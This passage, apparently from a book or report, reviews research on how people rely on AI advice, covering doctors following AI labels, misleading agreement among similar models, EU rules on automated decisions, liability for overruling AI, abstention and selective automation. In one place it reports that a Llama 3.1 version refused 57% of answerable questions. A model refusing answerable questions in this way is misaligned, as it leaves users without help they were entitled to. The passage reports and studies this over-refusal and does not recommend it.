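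The labels meant nothing. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, whatever their label. In the second, the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated how effective the drug was for each group on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | "Highly sensitive" | "Less sensitive" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
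| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

When the drug worked, the average physician left about 13 patients labeled "less sensitive" untreated. Treatment would have raised each one's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so following the labels led to six or seven fewer recoveries per physician.

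Some of this trust in the labels may have been reasonable. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. In groups this small, the two recovery rates could differ by up to about 28 percentage points by chance, so the physician couldn't rule out a moderate difference between the groups. The mistake in the second experiment is harder to excuse. A typical physician left about 26 patients untreated and saw about 18 of them recover anyway, which was strong evidence that the drug did little.

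Feedback was also less informative here than in many of the experiments that Berger and colleagues reviewed. In those, people saw the right answer to the question the AI had just answered, so a single case could show that the AI was wrong. The physicians saw only whether each patient recovered, and one patient's outcome couldn't prove a label wrong because the labels described how likely patients were to benefit. Physicians also never learned what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Those who followed the labels collected particularly poor evidence. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison.

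Much real work is closer to the physicians' situation. For example, a bank that rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid the loan. One solution is for the organisation to pool results from many users and learn from them. With 1,000 treated patients under each label, chance differences in recovery would rarely exceed about 4 percentage points, so a hospital could show its doctors that the labels made no difference.

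The experiments don't show that physicians trusted the labels because an AI produced them. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, without describing the labels as an AI's work. The physicians also knew nothing about the disease and may have assumed that someone had already tested the AI.

People can learn quickly when feedback is clear. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates. The players knew nothing about these AIs at first, but they could see how each one performed. When two AI teammates disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end. The tournaments had no comparison group without feedback, and each round had a different theme, so feedback may not explain the whole improvement.

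### Why agreement can mislead

Getting a second opinion from another AI is cheap, and agreement between two or more AIs can look like strong evidence. But as with a doctor and an AI reading the same X-ray, it is worth less when they make the same mistakes. Take three AIs that are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. On some questions they all repeat one shared answer, as they might if they had learned the same error from the same data. On the rest, they answer independently:

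| Questions with a shared answer | All three agree | Right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 93% |
| Half | 69% | 76% |
| All | 100% | 70% |

So as the AIs become more alike, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they're right. A person who sees only three matching answers can't tell which row applies. If they assume the AIs are independent, they will be 93% sure of the answer when the true chance that it's right may be barely above 70%.

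In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people respond to such panels. Participants in Japan predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They answered first, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each right in 70% of cases. People were more accurate with three AIs than with one on two of the tasks, and their accuracy on incomes rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. With five AIs, they were not significantly more accurate than with one on any task.

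With three AIs, people relied much more on the majority when it was unanimous. The table covers cases where a person's first answer differed from the majority's:

| Task | Switched to a right majority: unanimous | Split | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

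Unanimity reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance. A single dissenter in a panel of five made people noticeably less likely to switch to the majority's answer on the reoffending and dating tasks. A three-to-two split seems to have confused people, since they were no more accurate after seeing the advice than before.

The AIs in this experiment were closely related. Each was a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases using a series of questions. Tsuchiya and Baba trained all the trees for a task on the same 500 cases. Language models from different companies are less alike, but they learn from overlapping text and can share errors too.

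In the trivia tournaments, different people had built the AIs using several companies' models, and agreement between the AIs was more useful. Teams answered each bonus question, saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. Picking an AI's answer at random would have scored 59.4%, and always picking the better answer would have scored 77.6%. This is clear complementarity, although the question writers had deliberately chosen topics on which people and AIs have different weaknesses.

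Gor and colleagues found few reliance errors overall. Teams missed 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with an AI's right one, and abandoned a right answer for an AI's wrong one 1.7% of the time. But when one AI shared a team's wrong answer and the other AI was right, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams with a right answer abandoned it more than 10% of the time.

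Teams may have been reasonable to stick with an answer that one AI shared. The 64.5% covers only cases where that answer was wrong, and in trivia, where there are many possible wrong answers, two matching answers are often right. Confidence scores could have helped teams notice when a shared answer was wrong, but when people and AIs disagreed, choosing by confidence did little better than chance. Each AI's builder produced its scores differently, so 90% from one AI didn't mean the same as 90% from another.

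Before adding a second AI, an organisation can check how often both AIs were wrong on the same past cases. If the second AI repeats most of the first one's errors, showing people its predictions will make them more confident but not much more accurate.

### Legal duties to involve a person

In the European Union, an organisation can't always choose full automation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must still let people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

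Having a person approve each decision may not be enough to avoid the EU rule on automated decisions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used for credit scoring and recruitment. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. The article doesn't generally require a person to make every decision.

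The Act's rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Organisations should check the amended timetable for their own systems.

### Liability for overruling the AI

Doctors who are free to overrule an AI may still fear being held liable if they do. In an experiment published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025, more than 1,300 members of the US public acted as jurors in written malpractice cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, and half did when the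 AI had also missed the bleeding. When the AI had found it, 72.9% sided with the patient, according to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*.

The radiologist missed the bleed in every case, but jurors were much harsher when the radiologist had overruled a correct AI than when the AI had missed it too. None of the cases involved a doctor who followed a false alarm and ordered a needless test, so the experiment doesn't measure that legal risk. Missed diagnoses probably worry doctors more, though.

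For example, suppose that an AI flags a scan, but the doctor's examination lowers the estimated chance of cancer to 0.07. If a missed cancer counts as a harm of 9 and a needless biopsy as a harm of 1, as before, the expected harm is 0.07 × 9 = 0.63 from waiting and 0.93 from a biopsy, so the patient is better off waiting. But if missing a cancer that the AI had flagged would also bring the doctor legal trouble that counts as a harm of 10, the expected harm from waiting rises to 0.07 × 19 = 1.33, and the doctor orders the biopsy. The legal risk has lowered the doctor's threshold for ordering a biopsy from 0.10 to 0.05.

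If a court hears only that the AI flagged the scan, the penalty for wrongly dismissing the flag is the same whether the AI was 15% or 95% sure. A doctor who rightly doubts a low-scoring flag still takes the full legal risk by dismissing it. If the penalty is large enough, the doctor's safest policy is to follow every flag, however low the score. The organisation then pays for a human decision but gets nearly the same decisions as full automation. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients face extra tests and anxiety as a result.

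Jurors are less likely to side against a doctor for overruling an AI when they know how often it is wrong. AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, reports that the share of jurors siding against the radiologist in the brain-bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when they learned that half of the AI's alarms were false. Hospitals could therefore protect doctors by recording the AI's error rates and its confidence in each case. Confidence scores would probably not always help, since a doctor who overruled an alarm scored at 95% might look worse than one who overruled an alarm with no score.

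Jurors also care whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's advice. In a follow-up experiment with 282 people, the AI again found a bleed that the radiologist missed. Penn State reports that nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, with the AI's flag already visible. This fell to 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag. Reading every scan before seeing the AI's result takes more time, but it may be worthwhile for legal reasons even if it doesn't improve diagnosis.

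These cases were hypothetical, and real juries hear from experts and discuss the evidence together. Bettelheim notes that few legal precedents exist so far, and that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

Simply telling doctors that they are responsible doesn't seem to improve their decisions. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, asked 96 physicians in China to diagnose ten written cases, first alone and then with advice from GPT-5.2. The groups differed only in what they heard about responsibility:

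| Who was responsible | Right final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Nothing said | 59.2% |
| The physician fully | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers equally | 49.6% |
| Reminders of responsibility when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Only the reminders significantly improved accuracy. Physicians who shared responsibility equally also switched to the AI's answer more often than those who heard nothing, but they were no more accurate, so the reminders did more than increase switching. They may have prompted physicians to check the cases where checking was most useful. Each group had only 24 physicians, so the size of the gain is uncertain, and nobody faced a real lawsuit. Liu and Wu also warn that doctors might start to ignore such reminders over time.

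## Withholding advice when the model is unsure

Reminders and warnings leave the AI's prediction visible, but a designer can instead hide doubtful predictions if they expect them to do more harm than good. This is called abstention, and unlike selective automation, it leaves every decision to a person. Abstention can help only because people often give doubtful predictions too much weight. An ideal reasoner would never gain from it, because they would already give each prediction the weight it deserves.

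### How a system abstains

The basic procedure has three steps:

1. The model scores the case. Suppose it puts the chance of pneumonia at 0.55, which makes it 55% confident in "yes".
2. The system compares this confidence with a cutoff that the designer chose in advance, such as 70%.
3. If the confidence reaches the cutoff, the person sees the prediction. Otherwise, they see a message such as "No advice available".

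The score can come from the model's own confidence or from a second model used to find the first one's mistakes. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) examines withholding as a way to protect groups of patients for whom a model is less accurate.

The cutoff for answering should depend on how much harm a wrong answer does. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes training language models with a score that gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away λ (lambda) points for a wrong one, and gives 0 for "I don't know". The model should answer when its expected score for doing so is above 0, which means its chance of being right is above λ / (1 + λ). That cutoff is 50% if λ is 1 and 90% if λ is 9.

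That rule assigns no value to withholding advice, even though a doctor who gets no advice still makes a decision, which may well be right. The designer therefore needs to know how often the doctor would be right with the advice and how often without it.

### Fewer cases with advice, but better advice

A higher cutoff makes the remaining advice more accurate but leaves more people without any. Suppose a calibrated system makes 100 yes-or-no predictions, with 95% confidence in 40 of them, 80% in 30 and 60% in 30:

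| Cutoff | Cases with advice | Advice that is right | Wrong predictions withheld | Right predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 70 | 89% | 12 | 18 |
| 95% | 40 | 95% | 18 | 42 |

Both cutoffs withhold more right predictions than wrong ones. Almost any calibrated system that answers yes-or-no questions will have this problem, because even its least confident answers are right at least half the time. Withholding these answers improves decisions only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

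Language models can withhold too many answers. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest share of false answers when it did answer, but refused 57% of the questions that had an answer.

A system can better choose when to give advice if it also has the person's own judgment. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked 1,096 people to estimate the chance that defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. Participants gave a first estimate, and a trained policy then determined whether they saw the AI's. The policy had been trained on 6,250 earlier estimates to identify when the AI was likely to be closer to the truth than the person. Other groups saw the AI's estimate always, never, at random, or exactly when it was closer.

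The score in the table is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better. The last two columns count any estimate above 30% as "high risk":

| When people saw the AI's estimate | Score | Rule-breakers rated low risk | Others rated high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 36% | 53% |
| At random | 0.755 | 44% | 39% |
| Always | 0.770 | 42% | 38% |
| When the trained policy chose | 0.781 | 51% | 23% |
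| When the AI was in fact closer | 0.825 | 38% | 20% |

The trained policy showed advice for only 37% of the estimates, yet people did better than when they always saw it. Withholding advice at random did not have this benefit, so the choice of cases matters. But the trained policy achieved only a fifth of the gain that came from knowing the answers in advance. It also changed the kind of mistake people made, since they missed more of the defendants who went on to break the rules. A court that considers those mistakes much worse than others might prefer to show the advice every time.

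### When people know that advice is missing

Researchers often evaluate abstention by simulation. They collect answers from people and an AI separately, then calculate how the two would do together. When the AI would abstain, they use the answers people gave on their own. This assumes that people who read "the model defers to you" decide exactly as they would without an AI.

An early experiment found that people did better than this assumption predicts. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether wildlife photos contained an animal. A real model's score for every photo had fallen in its uncertain range. People were right 58.4% of the time when they saw only the photo, and 61.9% when they also read "AI model deferred". The researchers suggest that the message made people concentrate harder because it implied that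 the photo was difficult. Adding the model's prediction to the message cancelled most of the gain.

In medicine, the assumption failed in a more worrying way. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 259 clinicians on cases of acute respiratory failure like those in Jabbour's 2023 experiment. Each patient could have one or more of the same three causes, such as pneumonia, or none of them. Clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system replaced most of the wrong predictions with "the model defers to you" but still showed its predictions for the patient's other possible causes.

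These are the results for the conditions on which the system withheld its advice in the second group:

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients left untreated who needed treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients treated who didn't need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the AI's incorrect predictions removed almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still left more patients untreated than they did without AI. A simulation would have predicted the rates in the first column, where 31% of these patients went untreated, instead of the actual 42%. Jabbour and colleagues note that failing to treat acute respiratory failure may be more harmful than giving unnecessary treatment.

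The evidence on overall accuracy is less clear. The gap between 55% and 62% could be chance, and the researchers did not directly test whether 55% was better than 50%. Their main planned measure was also the accuracy of diagnoses, not treatments. By that measure, withholding the wrong predictions raised accuracy from 53% to 62%, close to the 63% clinicians achieved without AI. Clinicians also missed more conditions than without AI (46% compared with 39%), but this difference was not significant.

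Clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction for a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it. They had to confirm beforehand that when the AI showed no prediction, it "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but they may not have kept this in mind. The conditions with visible predictions may also have come to mind more easily. Neither problem could arise with the wildlife photos, because there was only one question for the AI to answer.

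The share of patients left untreated rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools at work and by only 2 points among those who had. This might mean experience with the tools helps, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference properly.

### What a real uncertainty score would do

Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, then added some noise so that about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. This let them study clinicians' reactions to withheld advice without depending on the quality of a particular uncertainty score, but no hospital could do the same with new patients, whose diagnoses aren't known yet. The wildlife model was still right on 57.7% of the photos where it was unsure. Withholding predictions based on a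 real score would hide much more good advice than Jabbour and colleagues' experiment did, and people would still see the model's confident errors.

The clinicians' results suggest roughly when withholding a prediction is worthwhile. Showing the mostly wrong predictions cut treatment accuracy by 12 points, while showing the others, which were right 91% of the time, raised it from 76% to 81%. If all right predictions help by the same amount and all wrong ones harm by the same amount, a right prediction adds about 7 points and a wrong one subtracts about 14. Showing a prediction is then better than having no AI only if the prediction is more than about 67% likely to be right.

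But when the AI withholds its advice, clinicians see a message saying so, and those who saw that message scored 7 points lower than they did without AI. If that loss is real, showing a prediction is better whenever it has more than about a 34% chance of being right. Calibrated yes-or-no predictions are right at least half the time, so the system should never withhold them. For diagnoses, the same calculation gives a cutoff of about 56%, so only the very least certain predictions would be worth withholding.

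These cutoffs are uncertain because the cases differed in difficulty and the estimates are noisy. They also assume that all mistakes are equally bad. Still, they suggest that a hospital with a well-calibrated model should withhold advice much less often than the experiment's main result might imply. There is a stronger reason to withhold advice when the model is badly calibrated for an identifiable group of patients, because its predictions for them could be wrong more often than right.

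### How silence affects later advice

When an AI abstains on one case, this can also change how people respond to its advice on the next. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses and methods recorded in advance. The analysis covered 455 people who each made eight financial decisions, such as how to invest a pension. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response, and could then change their answer.

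One group always got advice. The other saw "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random from the third to the sixth. The AI's advice was always sound, and on the last two decisions it advised both groups to switch to a good option they hadn't chosen. Any difference between the groups on those two decisions therefore came from how people reacted to the earlier abstentions, not from better advice.

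The results depended on how expert people thought they were. The "experts" below are the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest:

| | Experts: always advised | Experts: sometimes not | Others: always advised | Others: sometimes not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice on the last two decisions | 38.2% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental burden of using the AI (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.14 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
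| Right final answers, decisions 3–6 | 85% | 82% | 93% | 84% |
| Right final answers, last two decisions | 78% | 87% | 90% | 85% |

Abstention made experts more willing to follow later advice and seemed to make non-experts less willing. The difference between these effects was statistically significant, but the fall among non-experts alone was not. People's accuracy on the early questions did not predict how they responded to abstention, so their confidence in their own skill seems to have mattered instead.

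Wolczynski and colleagues argue that weighing each piece of advice tires people who trust their own judgement, and that occasionally withholding advice gives them a rest. Experts did report a lower burden, which fits this explanation. But the researchers estimate that the lower burden accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose. They also measured burden after the decisions, so it may not have caused any of the rise.

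The comparison group may explain part of the effect. When the AI withheld advice from one group, it told the other to switch to a particular good option, even if they had already chosen an equally good one. The always-advised group therefore saw the AI disagree with them about three times in the first six decisions, compared with once in the other group. These experts may have grown tired of needless corrections rather than of advice in general. The researchers found no sign that experts who saw more disagreement followed less advice later, but the always-advised group had only 55 experts.

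Abstention also immediately reduced how many of the middle decisions non-experts got right, because the system was withholding sound advice. A policy that withheld mostly bad advice would do less harm, but any policy based on a real score will sometimes withhold help that people need.

In the experiment on defendants, members of the public adopted the AI's exact estimate 68% of the time when it appeared at random, but only 31% of the time when it always appeared. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. It seems to conflict with the fall among non-experts in the finance experiment, but Noti and Chen's system withheld advice much more often, and their participants adjusted a percentage instead of choosing an option.

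### What people infer from silence

A system's abstention can carry information even for an ideal reasoner. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A calibrated system gives 850 patients a 2% chance, 100 patients a 40% chance and 50 patients an 86% chance, and it abstains on the middle group because it is least sure about them. A patient on whom the system abstains is then four times as likely as the average patient to have the disease, so a doctor would be wrong to take the abstention as reassurance.

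The hidden 40% could also have been enough to make the decision. If the threshold for testing is 10%, as it was for Anna's biopsy, all 100 of these patients should be tested. The hard cases are those with probabilities near 10%, but a system that abstains whenever its probability is close to 50% ignores this threshold.

If a system speaks only when its advice is likely to improve on a person's answer, silence can suggest that the answer is good rather than that the system is unsure. Participants in the finance experiment had read that the AI would give advice only when this would be "highly valuable" to them. Someone who had just chosen an option could reasonably take silence as approval, but the system was withholding advice at random.

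A stated reason could prevent some of these misunderstandings, but researchers know more about whether people like reasons than about whether reasons improve decisions. Nahar and colleagues showed 599 people an AI's responses to 18 questions. For some groups, the AI refused to answer two or four of the questions, and either gave no reason or said it had found too little or conflicting information. When it refused twice, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four times, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance.

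People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated false answers less accurate than true ones. They also didn't think an AI that sometimes refused to answer was more accurate when it did answer. Companies therefore have the same commercial reason to avoid refusals as to avoid hedging.

For a doctor, the most useful reason for withholding advice would probably rule out the wrong interpretation and suggest what to check, such as "Pneumonia not ruled out: the X-ray and blood tests conflict." None of these experiments tested such a message. A designer can also ask for the person's answer first and keep it when the system abstains, as Noti and Chen did. The abstention then can't change the answer on that case, although it can still affect how the person approaches the next one.

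## Automating the confident cases and handing over the rest

When a system only withholds advice, a person still decides every case, including those where the AI is almost certainly right. Selective automation lets the AI decide those cases, which saves time and stops people from overruling confident predictions that are usually right. The designer has to choose which cases to hand over to people.

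### The reject rule

In work on machines that read printed characters, the computer scientist C. K. Chow showed that a machine should refuse to guess when its expected loss from guessing is greater than the cost of refusing. If a person takes over the refused cases, that cost has two parts, because the person's time is worth something and the person can also be wrong. The rule becomes:

**hand over when machine's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of asking**

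For patients with a score of 0.3, automated decisions caused 0.70 units of harm per patient, while decisions by the doctor who examined them for lumps caused 0.61. The hospital should therefore hand these patients over to the doctor if the burden of an examination, measured in the same units, is less than 0.09, and let the system order the biopsies if it is more. At a score of 0.02, the expected harm from the system's decision to wait is only 0.18 units, so even a doctor who never made a mistake would be worth consulting only if the burden of an examination were less than that.

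Chow's original rule assigns the same penalty to every case the machine declines to decide, so the machine hands over the cases where its predictions are least certain. That works well if people are about equally good at all the cases, but often they aren't.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

Suppose a system has a 45% chance of being wrong about a blurry scan and a 15% chance of being wrong about a sharp one. If it ranked cases only by its own chance of error, it would hand the blurry scan to a doctor first. But if the doctor would also be wrong about that scan 45% of the time, handing it over doesn't reduce the chance of an error. If the doctor would be wrong about the sharp scan only 3% of the time, handing that one over reduces the chance of an error by 12 percentage points.

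In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) rank cases by a triage score, the person's expected error minus the machine's. The machine handles the cases with the highest scores. They also point out that automating some cases lets people spend longer on the rest. If doctors have time for 1,000 readings and the machine handles 800 of 1,000 scans, each of the other 200 can be read five times.

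They tested this on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to check for diabetic damage. The task was to decide whether the patient needed a specialist. Several doctors had graded each photograph separately, and the researchers treated a grade that doctors had agreed on after discussion as the correct one. To estimate the triage score, they trained two extra models, one to predict where doctors would disagree with each other and one to predict where the algorithm would disagree with the doctors.

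Doctors were wrong on about 5.5% of the photographs and the algorithm on about 4%. Splitting the photographs between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. In 1,000 photographs, full automation would prevent about 15 of the doctors' 55 errors, and splitting the work would prevent another five. The doctors were more likely than the algorithm to be right on only about 5% of the photographs, so handing over a few cases can reduce errors even when the algorithm is better on average.

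Sorting the photographs by the algorithm's uncertainty alone also beat both full automation and doctors working without the algorithm, but by less than the triage score did. Sorting them by the true difference in error rates, which no real system could know, did much better than either method. Raghu and colleagues suggest that predicting errors better may now be worth more than further small improvements in diagnosis.

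The triage score also picked out 44% of the photographs on which the algorithm made no errors at all, compared with 35% for doubt alone. An organisation that considers a machine's error much worse than a person's could still automate cases like these. But the algorithm might make errors on similar photographs in the next set.

These results come from grades that doctors had already given, so no doctor worked through a queue of hard cases passed on by an algorithm. Part of the gain came from having several doctors look at the same photograph, which a hospital can do only if it spends the time it saves on these extra readings.

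Other researchers, including Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag, train the prediction and the handover together, a method known as learning to defer. The system can give one of the usual answers or choose "ask the person", and during training, asking counts as right whenever the person's recorded answer was right. Training can then improve the model on cases that people find hard, at the expense of those they handle well. The method needs records of people's answers to many past cases, and the handover rule may go out of date when the staff change.

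### When the person chooses what to hand over

The user of an AI agent that books flights or buys goods often decides what to hand over, and the agent then acts without anyone reviewing its choice. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies what goes wrong when the user can't tell apart cases that the AI treats differently.

Suppose 100 possible purchases look alike to a shopper, who would make the right choice on 80% of them. An agent that can see market prices is right on 98% of one half and 60% of the other, or 79 of the 100. If the shopper can't tell which half a purchase belongs to, the best they can do is decide all 100 themselves and get 80 right. If they could tell, and were right on 80% of each half, they would let the agent decide the first half and get 49 + 40 = 89 right.

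An agent that could detect when it was likely to be wrong could solve this problem by handing the difficult purchases back to the user. Greenwood and colleagues consider agents that can't detect this, and show that the most accurate agent may then be the wrong one to build. Suppose an agent finds cheap flights with long stopovers for 60 business trips and 40 personal ones. The right choice is to reject these flights for business trips and accept them for personal ones, but the agent has no data on which kind of trip each one is. The user knows, and deciding alone would be right on 57 of the business trips and 20 of the personal ones.

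| Agent's policy | Agent alone | What the user hands over | User and agent together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reject | 60 right | Business trips | 60 + 20 = 80 right |
| Always accept | 40 right | Personal trips | 57 + 40 = 97 right |

The less accurate agent is the better partner because it does well on the trips the user finds hard. Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best agent is NP-hard in general. In their simulations, a designer who repeatedly retrained the agent for the cases users handed over often got a good agent, though not always the best one.

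Their model also assumes that users know how accurate the agent is on each kind of case they can recognise, but real users often don't. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, asked 240 people to use a simulated AI for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. The AI's accuracy differed between the tasks, but people who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of its accuracy started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, they changed their estimates only about half as much as the evidence justified. A system with calibrated scores can probably decide better than its users which cases to hand over.

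### Predicting how people will respond

A person's accuracy depends on what the AI tells them and which cases they receive, so a designer can't look it up as a fixed number. Agarwal and colleagues designed the fact-checking experiment discussed earlier, in which people overrated their own evidence, to deal with this problem.

They define V(x) as the chance that a person gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question after seeing a calibrated probability of x. The system acting alone is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), so if both mistakes are equally bad and the person's time is free, the rule is:

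**automate when V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)**

An ideal reasoner who sees the AI's prediction would never do worse than the AI alone, but a real person can. Suppose people who see a probability of 0.9 are right 85% of the time. The system should decide those cases itself, because it would be right 90% of the time if its probabilities are calibrated.

The key assumption is that people's accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys. Being told "70%" must have the same effect as being told that the AI's probability is equally likely to be 50% or 90%. If so, one experiment showing people exact probabilities is enough to predict the results of any other policy. For example, if a system gave the same message for equal numbers of cases at 0.4 and 0.6, people's accuracy would be V(0.5).

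The assumption fails when the person and the AI have the same evidence. In the extreme case, a person facing a question that the AI puts at 0.5 would have no idea of the answer either, and would be right half the time. But a message could also average 0.5 because it covers equal numbers of cases with probabilities of 0 and 1. The person would then know every answer and be right every time, even though the message gives the same probability.

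V(x) also shows whether people should see the exact probability. If V(x) is convex, meaning its graph curves upwards like a bowl, replacing different probabilities with one message can lower accuracy but never raise it. In the experiment, people's estimated accuracy was 73% at a probability of 0.24, 64% at 0.57 and 79% at 0.81. Suppose 42 statements at 0.24 and 58 at 0.81 all come with the same message. Their average probability is 0.57, so people get about 64 right. If people see the two probabilities separately, they get about 76 right.

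If exact probabilities made people put in much less effort, the curve could have a different shape and a vaguer message might work better, as Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters suggested. The fact-checkers did put in less effort when the AI was confident, but the effect was too small to outweigh the value of the information.

### Stage 1: finding the cut-offs

In July 2024, 1,501 US adults each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw a calibrated probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access, but they could search the web. They earned a bonus for each right answer and learned the truth after every statement. They knew that 65.4% of the statements were true.

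Overall, people were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%. But the averages hide a large difference between confident and doubtful predictions:

| Probability that the statement is true | People who see it | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 73% | 76% |
| 0.50 | 62% | 50% |
| 0.57 | 64% | 57% |
| 0.81 | 79% | 81% |

People did better than the AI when its predicted probability was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside that range. The best policy was therefore to automate the cases outside the range and let people decide the rest, showing them the exact probability.

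Agarwal and colleagues also worked out the best policy for a system that doesn't show people the AI's probability that a statement is true. It automates slightly more cases, those with a probability of at most 0.39 or at least 0.68. People judging the rest learn only that 57% of them are true. Handing over a statement near either cutoff is less useful under this policy because people don't find out that the AI leans towards one answer.

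### Stage 2: testing the policies

In September 2024, a new group of 2,000 people each judged eight statements under each of five policies. Where a policy automated some cases, people judged only the others, and the researchers calculated the AI's accuracy on the automated ones. The last column spreads people's time over all the statements, including those that nobody had to read:

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
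|---|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, show the probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |
| Automate confident cases, show no probability for the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |
| People decide every case and see the probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
| People decide every case and see a three-level signal | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
| People decide every case without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |

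Selective automation with the probability shown beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points and augmentation by 2.6, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. It also took people less than half as much time as augmentation did.

Compared with full automation, though, the gain takes a lot of human time. For every 1,000 statements, people worked for about five and a half hours to get 16 more right, or about 20 minutes for each extra right answer. This time is the cost of asking in the reject rule. If an organisation wants a human judgement only when it raises the chance of a right answer by at least 10 percentage points, it should hand over a statement at 0.50, where the gain is 12 points, and automate one at 0.57, where the gain is 7.

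Once the AI had taken the confident cases, showing people its probability for the others raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44). This is because V(x) is fairly flat between 0.33 and 0.69, so people do about equally well wherever the AI's probability falls in that range. Showing the probability helped much more when people had to decide every case, raising accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, because they then also saw the AI's confident predictions.

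A more complex system could ask people for their own probabilities and combine them with the AI's using a formula. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best such formula would be right 75.3% of the time, hardly better than dividing the cases between people and the AI. On this task, nearly all the accuracy people could add came from deciding the cases the AI was unsure about.

The stage 1 predictions were all within 1.6 points of the results, which is good evidence that V(x) is useful for comparing designs. At the lowest and highest levels of the three-level signal, people scored 73% and 78%. V(x) predicted 73% and 79%, whereas treating people's accuracy as fixed, as triage methods usually do, would have given predictions of 61% and 74%.

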